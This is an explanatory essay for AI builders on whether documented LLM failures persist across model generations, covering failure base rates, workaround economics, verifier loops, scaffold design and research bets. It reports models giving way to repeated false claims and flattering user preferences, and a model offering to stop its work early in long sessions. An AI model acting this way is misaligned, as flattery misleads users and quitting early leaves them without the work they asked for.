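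The line can also fall when no model has improved. If eight of the ten earliest models were small but only two of the ten latest were, the average in this example would drop from 0.29 to 0.07 just because the mix of sizes had changed. A builder should ignore the line and look at the results for models of the size they intend to use.

A relative measure is also a poor guide to whether a failure still matters. If the rate of fake citations had fallen from 55% to 11%, e would have been 0.2 and the claim would have expired, but a bibliography with one invented reference in nine would still be unacceptable. Conversely, a bias that shifted 2% of decisions in 2023 and still does today has persisted, but many applications could ignore it.

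Choosing widely cited claims probably makes expiry look more common than it is. Developers read these papers, and an embarrassing example gives them a reason to fix that failure before others. Famous findings also tend to be striking, and luck or the quirks of one model probably exaggerated some of them. Those effects would shrink on a second test even if models had not improved. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which should catch the worst cases.

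Their method cannot distinguish a general fix from a patch, because it reuses published set-ups that developers may have trained on. For example, after Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, anyone who reran only the "strawberry" question would have thought the model could count letters, although it still often miscounted a's. Training on published tests cannot fully explain the 22 expired claims, since planning also improved on freshly generated tasks. Finding out how much it explains would require writing new items for each expired claim and checking whether the failure returned.

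Reusing the same prompt across model versions causes a related problem. In the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found that the newer version of GPT-4 needed slightly different prompts to show what it could do. So a newer model that still fails on a prompt written for GPT-3.5 might succeed with a better one.

The overall pattern holds despite these objections. Even if a quarter of the "expired" verdicts were wrong, about a third of the claims would still have expired. But because of these objections, a builder should not decide what to do about a particular failure on the basis of a single verdict.

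### Do models still give way under pressure?

One claim that no longer holds is that models abandon correct answers when challenged. In September 2026, two months before Queen and Zou published, the University of Arizona announced a study that seems to show they still do. Its senior author, Marvin Slepian, said that the work had spanned three years and "there's still the same unfixed characteristics" (University of Arizona News, 2026).

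*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. Annotators who did not know which model had replied marked every response as accepting or rejecting the statement. GPT-3.5 accepted three of the 100 statements on the first prompt and 18 on the fiftieth. It accepted the falsehood in 12.3% of its 5,000 responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 3.1%, and the other five models each did so in less than 1.5%, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.08%, or four responses.

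These numbers support Queen and Zou more than they contradict them. A fifth of GPT-3.5's rate is about 2.5%, so if the original finding had come from GPT-3.5, five of the six newer models would fall in the expired zone and Gemini would count as weakened. Slepian is right that the failure still occurred in every model, but it had become much rarer.

The seven models were also old. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, about 20 months before the announcement. Delays like this are common in journals. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published in the year to July 2026. In the 25 journal articles, the newest model tested was typically 395 days old at publication, compared with 56 days in the 14 preprints. Only three of the 40 studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model. Iacono picked the studies by hand, so these figures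 don't describe the whole field, but they are a good reason to check which models were tested before accepting a claim about LLMs in general.

Hedrih reports that some models in the Arizona study did go back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which a test with a single challenge would miss. An average of 1.5% means 75 bad responses out of 5,000, which could all come from two conversations in which the model gave in early and stayed wrong, or from 75 conversations with one slip each. In the second case, most users who kept insisting would at some point get the model to agree with them.

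Other parts of the study are weaker evidence. In a second experiment, the researchers argued with the models using a series of 33 increasingly forceful prompts that ended in insults. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it answered sarcastically and annotators could not reliably tell what it meant. In a third experiment, the researchers showed the models their own earlier errors in a new conversation. Four models corrected all of their errors and Claude corrected none, though it had only four to correct.

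Newer work suggests that milder pressure still sways models. In a study accepted for a 2026 computational linguistics conference, researchers had models make true and false statements about films and books and then check them. The researchers then presented each model with its own false statements in a friendly form, such as "I really love the scene where …". According to the researchers' account in Stuff (2026), models sometimes accepted a statement that they had just identified as false. The Laconia Daily Sun reports that Claude resisted best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. A*STAR Research's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) reports that even leading models can give in to persistent misleading arguments, and describes a training method that uses examples of both good and bad persuasion. The method needs both because a model that never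 changed its mind would also ignore a user who was right.

Giving way to the user therefore seems to be several failures that have changed in different ways. Models have mostly stopped dropping a right answer when someone challenges it. They still sometimes accept a false premise when the user presents it as a compliment or a shared memory, and they have become more likely to praise whatever the user prefers. Reading only the expired verdict would lead someone to underestimate the problem, while the Arizona announcement alone would give the impression that nothing had changed.

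### Predictions by name

Prominent people's predictions about what will never happen, or will happen next year, are bolder than experimental findings. The table lists three predictions by sceptics and three by optimists. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
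| LeCun, January 2022 | No text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it | Wrong. GPT-3.5 could answer the question within a year |
| Marcus, May 2022 | In 2029, AI will not be able to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Not yet due, but in trouble |
| Marcus, March 2024 | "No massive advance" in 2024, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one | Right about GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Debatable otherwise, because o1 appeared in September 2024 |
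| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change what companies produce | Graded as missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in "three to six months" | Missed on the date |

The verdicts on the three optimists agree with AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions. By mid-August it had settled five of the 12 forecasts it tracks, and one of those five had come true. That forecast was for a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think achieved with 35 points out of 42. The site deliberately collects the loudest claims, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often optimists are right.

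Some of these grades depend on how the forecasts are read. Altman wrote "may", so he could say he never committed himself. Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, and Anthropic said in 2026 that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, so he seems to have been wrong mainly about the speed. The judgement that Altman missed has held up more clearly. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) was still recording evidence against his forecast, including a report that Meta had abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% and rely on agents.

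Sceptics did badly when they said that models would never do a particular small task, and optimists when they set an early date for something that requires a whole organisation to change. Taelin, for example, made the sceptics' mistake with a puzzle that cost him $10,000 in a day. Builders can learn from both mistakes, because a model may soon manage a task it fails today but still take years to become dependable enough to replace the people who do it.

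Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun still considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI. A correct answer to his table example does not refute this wider view, because a model can learn to give that answer without understanding how objects behave. But nobody can refute the view until he says what LLMs will still be unable to do, and by when.

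Marcus has been more willing to commit himself. His 2029 prediction is demanding because it covers any published proof, but AI can now write very long proofs that pass computer verification. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months. That is a reasonable account of how the proof came about, but it expresses a narrower doubt than he could have raised in 2022, and a proof of similar difficulty without such a guide would settle it.

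### Using the record as a base rate

In Queen and Zou's study, 11 of the 50 claims persisted or strengthened. A builder who knows nothing else about a failure might start with this base rate (the overall frequency) and assume a 22% chance that it will last.

The builder then tests the failure, for instance by training on part of a family of tasks and checking the rest. No such test is perfect. Let us assume that it flags 80% of the failures that will last and also, wrongly, 30% of those that will pass. Among 1,000 failures, 220 will last and the test flags 176 of them. The other 780 will pass and it flags 234 of those. That makes 410 flagged failures, of which 176 last:

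P(lasts, given a flag) = (0.22 × 0.8) / (0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

A flagged failure is therefore still more likely to be temporary than lasting, even though the test catches most lasting ones. People who skip this calculation tend to think of the 80% and conclude that the failure is almost certainly permanent. An unflagged failure has only about a 7% chance of lasting (44 of 590), so the test is more reliable when it doesn't flag a failure than when it does. If a second test with the same error rates also flags the failure, the chance that it will last rises to 67%, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, which they don't if they share the same badly written prompt.

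The chance that a flagged failure will last depends heavily on the base rate. The rate of 11 in 50 comes from a small sample, and the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 35%, which would put a flagged failure's chance of lasting between 28% and 59%. The definition of "lasting" matters even more. If weakened failures also count, because a rarer error would still lose the builder customers, the base rate becomes 28 out of 50, or 56%, and a flag raises it to 77%.

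A new failure may also differ from the 50 earlier claims in ways that raise or lower the estimate. The letting agency's assistant guesses at unclear messages, but does so much less often when its prompt tells it to ask. It can evidently recognise many ambiguous messages, so the failure is more one of judgement than of ability, and judgement has been slower to improve. Of the ten claims about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three persisted or strengthened. If we start from 30% instead of 22%, a flag would bring the chance of persistence to 53%, but ten claims about grading are weak evidence for how an assistant will handle tenants' messages.

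Failures are also more likely to be fixed when developers know about them. Thousands of people knew that models miscounted the letters in "strawberry", including everyone who could fix it, but probably nobody at an AI company has heard of the agency's problem. It will go away only if general progress happens to remove it, so the record of famous failures is probably too encouraging a guide to obscure ones.

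Failures in this autumn's best models may also be harder to remove than the average failure of 2023, because of a selection effect. Most of the 50 claims describe models from before the recent gains in reasoning. Those gains removed many easy failures together, and the current failures are ones that survived them. But some of the claims date from late 2025 and have had less than a year to be overturned. If models also keep improving faster than they did in 2023, the share that lasts could fall below 22%.

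A low base rate of lasting failures doesn't show that any particular failure has gone. Reiter (2026) discusses a study in which people used an LLM to work out what might be wrong with a patient. People using GPT-4o named a relevant condition 42% to 54% of the time, while people without an LLM, who could use other sources such as web search, did so 55% to 67% of the time. Reiter writes that newer models may well do better, but that somebody has to run the experiment before anyone claims they do. Given how earlier failures have fared, the gap has more likely than not narrowed, but a clinic that relied on that alone would be guessing whether an LLM would help its patients.

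## Deciding whether to build around a failure or wait

Even if a failure will probably pass, developers still have to decide what to do about it now. The letting agency's assistant still guesses the meaning of about 20% of unclear messages, so some tenants go to the wrong building. The agency could wait for a better model, change the scaffold, train the model not to guess, add a checker outside the model, narrow what the assistant does, or keep a person in the loop.

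### Matching the response to the failure

When a model fails only sporadically, another try will probably work. If there is no way to check the answers, the builder can generate several and use the most common one. If software can check them, it is better to retry until one passes.

Retries don't help when the model always gets an input wrong, but a checker does, because it rejects the wrong answer so that the application can pass it to a person. Checkers therefore suit systematic failures that software can recognise, such as saying a flat is available without looking it up.

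It is harder to catch the assistant guessing at unclear messages, because no database records which building a tenant had in mind. Failures like this call for a redesign. The agency could have tenants pick the flat from a list before typing, so the message doesn't have to identify it. Or it could let the assistant answer questions but not book viewings.

RunLLM, which answers technical support questions, combines a narrower product with a person in the loop. According to its makers' newsletter, The AI Frontier, the software replies only when it has enough support for an answer. Otherwise it hands the question to a person, along with the details they need to avoid starting again. The makers report, without giving figures, that the companies paying for it prefer this caution, although the people asking the questions are disappointed.

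Training can fix a systematic failure if the gains extend beyond the training examples, but the builder has to repeat it for every new model. It can also make a model dependent on one scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 percentage points in another.

| Response | Failures it suits | Main drawback |
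|---|---|---|
| Wait | Ones that shrink with each model and do little harm meanwhile | Nobody knows how long it will take |
| Retry or vote | Sporadic ones | Every request costs more |
| Change the scaffold | Ones due to missing information or confusing tools | The change may hold back the next model |
| Train a fix | Systematic ones with many good examples | Each new model needs training again |
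| Add a checker | Systematic ones that software can recognise | It enforces only what somebody specified |
| Narrow the product | Ones nobody can check, on requests users can do without | The product does less |
| Keep a person in the loop | Rare, costly or irreversible ones | The cost grows with use |

### When a workaround pays for itself

Suppose a national chain of letting agents has the same problem. A workaround would cost $60,000 to build and $2,000 a month to maintain, and would prevent $10,000 a month in wasted viewings. The time it takes to recover the cost is

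payback = build cost / (monthly benefit − monthly upkeep) = 60,000 / 8,000 = 7.5 months

The workaround is therefore a good purchase only if the failure is likely to last. Suppose the failure disappears at a constant rate r per month, in the way a radioactive atom decays. It then lasts 1/r months on average, and building pays if

8,000 / r > 60,000

So r must be below about 13% a month, which corresponds to a half-life of about 5.2 months. At exactly that rate, the failure has a 63% chance of disappearing before the chain recovers its money, but building still breaks even on average because the failure sometimes lasts for years.

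If the failure fades gradually instead of vanishing all at once, the case for building is weaker, because the benefit shrinks while the upkeep stays the same. The chain should then remove the workaround when its benefit falls to $2,000 a month, regardless of the $60,000 already spent. Building pays only if the failure shrinks by less than about 8% a month (a half-life of more than 8.7 months).

In practice, nobody knows r, but a builder can start with a 22% chance that a failure will last, based on the record of earlier claims. If lasting failures continue throughout the chain's three-year planning period and the others have a half-life of four months, a failure lasts about 12 months on average. The workaround then brings in an average of about $99,000, which is $39,000 more than it cost to build. Because it still has a 57% chance of losing money, a builder who considered only the most likely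 outcome would wrongly decide to wait.

Waiting for a specific model is easier to assess. If a new model is due in two months, waiting gives up $16,000 of net benefit but saves $60,000 if the model removes the failure. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the model removes the failure is above about 27%, assuming the chain would build the workaround if the failure persisted.

Keeping a person in the loop is often the best option while waiting for a failure to pass, because there is little to build. If staff could prevent the same losses for $6,000 a month, using them would cost less than the workaround for the first 15 months.

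### LLM-Modulo: let the model propose and software check

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed proposal for outside checkers, based on the argument that LLMs can neither make reliable plans nor check them, but are good at suggesting ideas. Part of the evidence came from graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. When GPT-4 criticised its own colourings, the results got worse because it failed to recognise correct ones and replaced them.

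LLM-Modulo therefore leaves the checking to other software:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. Translators, which can be LLMs, convert the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for instance whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics, which can also be LLMs, judge style and preferences.
4. If the plan fails, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt. The prompt may just ask for another try, or it may list the errors or suggest a correction.
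5. The model writes a new plan, and the loop continues until every hard critic accepts one or the rounds run out.

For classical planning tasks, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that checks a plan against a formal description of what each action requires and changes. An expert writes that description once for each domain, with an LLM's help, and the user fills in missing details of each problem. Nobody prompts the model by hand inside the loop, because that would take too long and a person who knows the answer can reveal it without noticing.

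With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the success rate reached 82% in Blocks World and 70% in Logistics. GPT-4 alone had solved about 35% of 600 Blocks World tasks. When the researchers disguised the names in Blocks World, the loop's success rate was only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a valid plan. On a travel-planning benchmark, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 0.7% with the best prompting methods. The loop did about six times as well, which is still only around 4%.

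Kambhampati and colleagues' premise holds up poorly now that LLMs rival classical planners on new tasks, but the loop doesn't depend on it. Better models reduce the number of tries the loop needs. If tries succeed independently, a model that is right 35% of the time needs about three on average, and one that is right 95% of the time needs just over one. The guarantee remains useful because someone who relies on the better model alone doesn't know which 5% of its plans are wrong.

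That guarantee requires a sound checker, one that never accepts a wrong plan. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the application retries until something passes. If the model is right 60% of the time, about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right only 10% of the time, 31% are wrong. Answers that pass an imperfect checker are therefore least reliable on the hardest inputs, where the builder most needs the checker.

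Even a sound checker guarantees only that the plan fits the description the checker was given. The agency's checker could confirm that a flat is free and the calendar has an opening, and still accept a viewing at the wrong building. Somebody also has to write the checker. Kambhampati's *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, a set of tutorial slides, makes this point about simulators, which can serve as checkers but "don't fall from the sky".

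Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that where a conventional solver can handle the problem, it may be orders of magnitude cheaper than the loop. The loop is most useful when no solver accepts the problem as people state it, but software can still check the answer. In travel planning, for example, a program can add up the prices in an itinerary far more easily than it can interpret what a family wants from a holiday.

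### *The Bitter Lesson* and the scaffold

Many engineers expect better models to make most scaffolding unnecessary. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later holds them back. In his view, general methods that can use ever more computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtake these systems.

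In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, although far more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

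An instruction telling a coding agent to finish one feature before starting another is human knowledge of this kind. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, predicts that almost all such code will "dissolve into the next generation of models", and that teams that treat it as permanent will spend a year removing it.

Sutton's argument is about decades of research, and he grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. A workaround that pays for itself in 7.5 months can be worth building even if a better model later makes it useless. Sutton also favours search, and a loop that proposes and tests plans is a form of search. His essay is therefore a better argument against telling a model how to plan than against checking its plans.

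### What builders have been able to remove

Anthropic published a detailed example in March 2026. One of its engineers had built a scaffold for long coding jobs around Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early as it neared the limit of how much text it could take in. To prevent this, the scaffold cleared the history and started a fresh agent with handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so the engineer dropped these resets.

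The engineer then tried to simplify the rest all at once. Performance fell, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the agent no longer needed to work in "sprints" of one feature each, and worked coherently on a music program for over two hours without them. The engineer kept a planning agent, because the builder attempted less without it, and an evaluating agent, which clicked through the finished program and found problems such as users being unable to drag clips along the timeline. On tasks that the new model handled reliably alone, the evaluator was a waste of money.

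This is one engineer's judgement of a few expensive runs, but other evidence supports it. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its newest models, with no measurable loss on coding tests. One deleted rule was to write no comments by default. It had prevented many bad comments by older models but was wrong for complicated code that needed explaining. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes internal tests in which leaner instructions raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut costs by 33% to 67%.

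These results are good evidence about ordinary coding but weaker evidence about rare disasters. Anthropic had added strong guidance partly to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. If a removed rule had prevented one disaster in 10,000 sessions, a normal set of coding tests would almost certainly not show the difference.

The best controlled evidence is from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), which compared different scaffolds on machine-learning problems using the same model, hardware and time. Letting the model run code and edit files itself had by far the largest effect. Beyond that, elaborate search and teams of agents brought no significant gain. On 14 tasks, a single agent reached medal standard 56% of the time, compared with 33% for three agents that could message each other. The single agent matched or beat four specialised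 systems with every frontier model. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one specialised system did better on average, though its lead in medals could be due to chance.

### Where the scaffold still decides the result

Weaker models make more errors that a scaffold can correct. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and the best one raised its score from 0.489 to 0.912. Stronger models have less to gain, and a scaffold can break what they already do correctly. *HarnessX* (2026) had an LLM revise scaffolds, which improved results for 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The weakest model consistently gained the most.

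A poor scaffold can also greatly lower a good model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. However, some large gaps arise because the adapter connecting a scaffold to the benchmark is poor. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

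Liu and Han compared three widely used coding scaffolds on seven models, and reran the same combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a rerun. But OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with one model, apparently because it doesn't continue replies that hit the length limit, and 14 points higher than one of them with another model. So the choice between well-made scaffolds seems to matter little on average, but builders can't assume this holds for their own model.

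Applications with strict rules may be more sensitive to the scaffold. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), the model qwen3.8-flash-next complied with banking conduct rules in 93.6% of cases when the scaffold included a reviewer and in 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy. Another model showed no detectable effect. The letting agency could test for this by first putting its pet policy in the prompt and then making the model search for it.

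Some scaffolds may also stay useful for a theoretical reason. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses nested brackets and a maze-like puzzle to argue that a model able to carry out every step of a procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure. A larger model might be able to, so the result doesn't mean the scaffold will always be needed.

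Some parts of an agent harness become more useful as models improve. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives the example of compaction, in which a model summarises its earlier work to make room for more. With the same set-up on a web-search benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. Sonnet 4.5's score stayed flat however much compaction it was allowed, so a builder who tested compaction with that model might have abandoned it just before it began to work.

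Other parts of a scaffold are needed however capable the model is. They supply private data, ask the user before an irreversible action, and keep passwords away from code that the model writes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that giving an agent a password with narrow permissions still relies on an assumption about what the model can't do with it. The company instead keeps passwords where the agent's code can't reach them. Better models may be a reason to strengthen such protections.

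### Keeping the test and dropping the workaround

*Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) recommends that whenever an agent makes a mistake, the builder should engineer a solution that prevents it from ever happening again. If every solution is another instruction, the prompt soon fills with rules that people are afraid to delete. A builder can avoid this by saving each failure as a test when adding the workaround, along with some similar cases and some ordinary cases that the workaround might harm. The builder should also be able to turn off each workaround separately.

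When a new model arrives, the builder runs all the tests with every workaround on, then reruns them with each workaround switched off in turn. OpenAI similarly advises removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, rerunning the same tests, and keeping whatever corrects a measured gap. If two workarounds prevent the same failure, each will look useless while the other is on, so after deleting one, the builder has to test the other again.

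Small tests will miss most differences. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a gap of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a gap of about five points 80% of the time. They also recommend rerunning the unchanged set-up to show how much results vary by chance.

In an invented example, the agency tries a new model on 200 cases of each kind.

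| Workaround | What the agency counts | With it | Without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ask about unclear messages | Wrong guesses | 5 | 6 | Delete |
| The same instruction | Needless questions on clear messages | 24 | 6 | Delete |
| Code that requires a lookup before calling a flat free | Invented vacancies | 0 | 5 | Keep |
| Calendar that writes out the month | Misread dates | 0 | 0 | Keep, since it costs nothing |

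Deleting the instruction to ask could still raise the rate of wrong guesses by up to about four percentage points, so the results don't prove that the instruction has become useless. But if the agency gets 1,000 clear messages and 100 unclear ones a month, deleting it would avoid about 90 needless questions and add at most about four wrong guesses.

An instruction can become harmful in this way when the model's behaviour changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, sometimes when the user would prefer it to proceed. It is also more sensitive to instructions left in old files, which OpenAI strongly recommends auditing. An agency that moved to Astra might have to replace its instruction to ask for clarification with guidance on when to proceed without it.

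Researchers should keep their tests after removing the workarounds, because old failures can return. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions the model occasionally offers to stop or hand over its work, most often when the scaffold shows a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic's first suggestion is to hide the countdown. The behaviour resembles the one that had disappeared with Opus 4.5.

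## Choosing research directions

The letting agency can delete a workaround in an afternoon once a new model makes it unnecessary, but a researcher who spends two years training models to detect unclear requests can't get those years back if the next model detects them anyway. Researchers therefore have to guess whether a problem will still exist when they finish, as well as how much it matters and whether they can solve it.

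### A rough way to compare two directions

A simple comparison multiplies four guesses:

score = value if solved × chance the problem still exists when the work is done × chance of success × share that others would not have supplied

The last factor matters because a method that another team would have published in the same month adds very little.

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two projects. Project A would stop models from losing track of instructions in long conversations. Project B would teach them to notice when a request is unclear in a way nobody foresaw.

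| | Value | Still exists | Success | Not supplied by others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Project B | 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.77 |

Project B comes out ahead, although it is worth less and will probably fail. All eight inputs are guesses, but some are better supported than others. To estimate the chance that a problem will still exist, researchers can start from the record of earlier claims. If 22% of failures last and the rest have a half-life of four months, as in the example of the national chain, a failure has a 25% chance of outlasting an 18-month project and a 68% chance of outlasting a three-month one. A short project on a passing failure can therefore be worthwhile. Researchers have much less evidence for estimating what others would have supplied, because they can't see unpublished work. They are also probably too hopeful about their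 own ideas.

Modest changes to the guesses would reverse the ranking. Project A would rank first if the chance that its problem still exists were above 31%, rather than the 20% assumed, or if project B's chance of success were below 13%. If each of the eight guesses is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the probability that project B is really the better choice is a little under two in three. If project B's score were ten times project A's, that probability would be about 98%. The formula also leaves out how much work each project takes. If project B takes twice as much work, its score per unit of work is only 0.38.

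A close result like this is mainly useful for deciding which guess to check before starting. The researcher could test several generations of models for project A's failure. If the failure has hardly changed across them, the guess of 0.2 is too low.

The guesses also depend on each other. A problem that persists through several better models is probably harder than one that doesn't, so researchers should estimate their chance of solving it on the assumption that it will persist.

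### World models

Several well-known researchers have made much larger bets, each based on a different view of what LLMs lack. Yann LeCun thinks LLMs can't reliably predict what an action will do because they learn from descriptions of the world rather than from the world itself. He proposes building world models, which learn from observation, often of video, and predict the consequences of possible actions. A robot could then try several movements in its world model before making one.

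In a 2024 experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues (described in a Chinese overview, Huxiu 2026), a language model trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York gave sensible routes, but its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67% when 1% of the streets were closed and it had to make detours. The model was trained only on directions, so this is weak evidence about today's LLMs. Humanity's First Exam is better evidence for LeCun's view, because models from late 2026 still made many spatial errors on it.

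LeCun favours a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts every pixel in a video of a tree must predict how each leaf will move. A JEPA turns the visible and hidden parts of the video into lists of numbers and learns to predict the hidden part's list from the visible part's. These lists can leave out the leaves' unpredictable movements and still represent a car passing behind the tree.

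In 2025, LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control a robot arm in unfamiliar laboratories, picking up and placing new objects with a 65% to 80% success rate. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were simple. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has since raised $1.03 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from his circle in May supported the theory behind JEPA but found current models still brittle. World model companies disclose little, so outsiders can't easily tell how far they have got, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story.

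According to Huxiu, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has the more basic objection that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI systems lack. Researchers don't know what such a model should represent, or whether representing physical reality would produce general intelligence. LeCun could therefore be right about the failure but wrong about the remedy, particularly if developers can fix the failure by training LLMs on more video. To test this, researchers could give a JEPA and an LLM-based system the same few hours of robot practice and compare them on tasks neither has practised.

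### Program search and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that LLMs mostly reapply patterns from their training and fail when a task needs a new rule. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

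Chollet's remedy is program search, in which the system generates small programs, runs them on the example pairs and keeps one that reproduces every pair. The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 50 possible operations at each step, there are about 15.6 billion six-step programs. If a neural network can narrow each step to five plausible operations, only 15,625 remain.

The early results supported his diagnosis. In 2024, GPT-4o scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1, although most of the puzzles are easy for people. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 76%. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 took longer, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual contest rose from 24.03% last year to 91.25% this December, with four teams above 85%.

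ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no stated rules or goal. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a scaffold that kept the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. Its best score with the standard scaffold, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, was 62.7%. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

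Part of the original failure came from the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but did badly on these games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to lost reasoning and missing compaction. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A researcher who had begun designing a new architecture in June because of the low scores would have been working on a problem that two settings largely removed.

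Chollet can still claim some credit for the remedy. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which an open LLM writes and tests programs for the grid puzzles, and another agent inspects and revises the results. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. This is program search, but an LLM does the searching, and it had to be good enough to propose useful programs. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary choices in design, inference and training.

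Search without a neural network is much less successful. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, evolved programs using built-in knowledge of shapes and patterns, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. The low cost matters because Chollet's definition covers efficiency as well as success. But the 2026 results are strong evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot find new rules at all, at least in small worlds where they can try things out.

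### Neurosymbolic systems

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks don't reliably apply abstract rules to unfamiliar cases. A child who learns to carry digits can add numbers of any length, whereas an LLM may succeed on lengths seen in training and fail beyond them. He recommends neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, databases and programs. The Tower of Hanoi results were good evidence for his diagnosis in 2025, since the models made errors even when the prompt contained the algorithm.

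Some of the best early results from combining neural and symbolic systems came from mathematics. In AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, a language model suggests extra points and lines for a diagram, and a symbolic program works out what follows from them. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, against 10 for the previous best method. Case and Danger added their symbolic solver to the neural system that won the 2025 ARC contest, and the combination scored 31.53%, higher than either alone.

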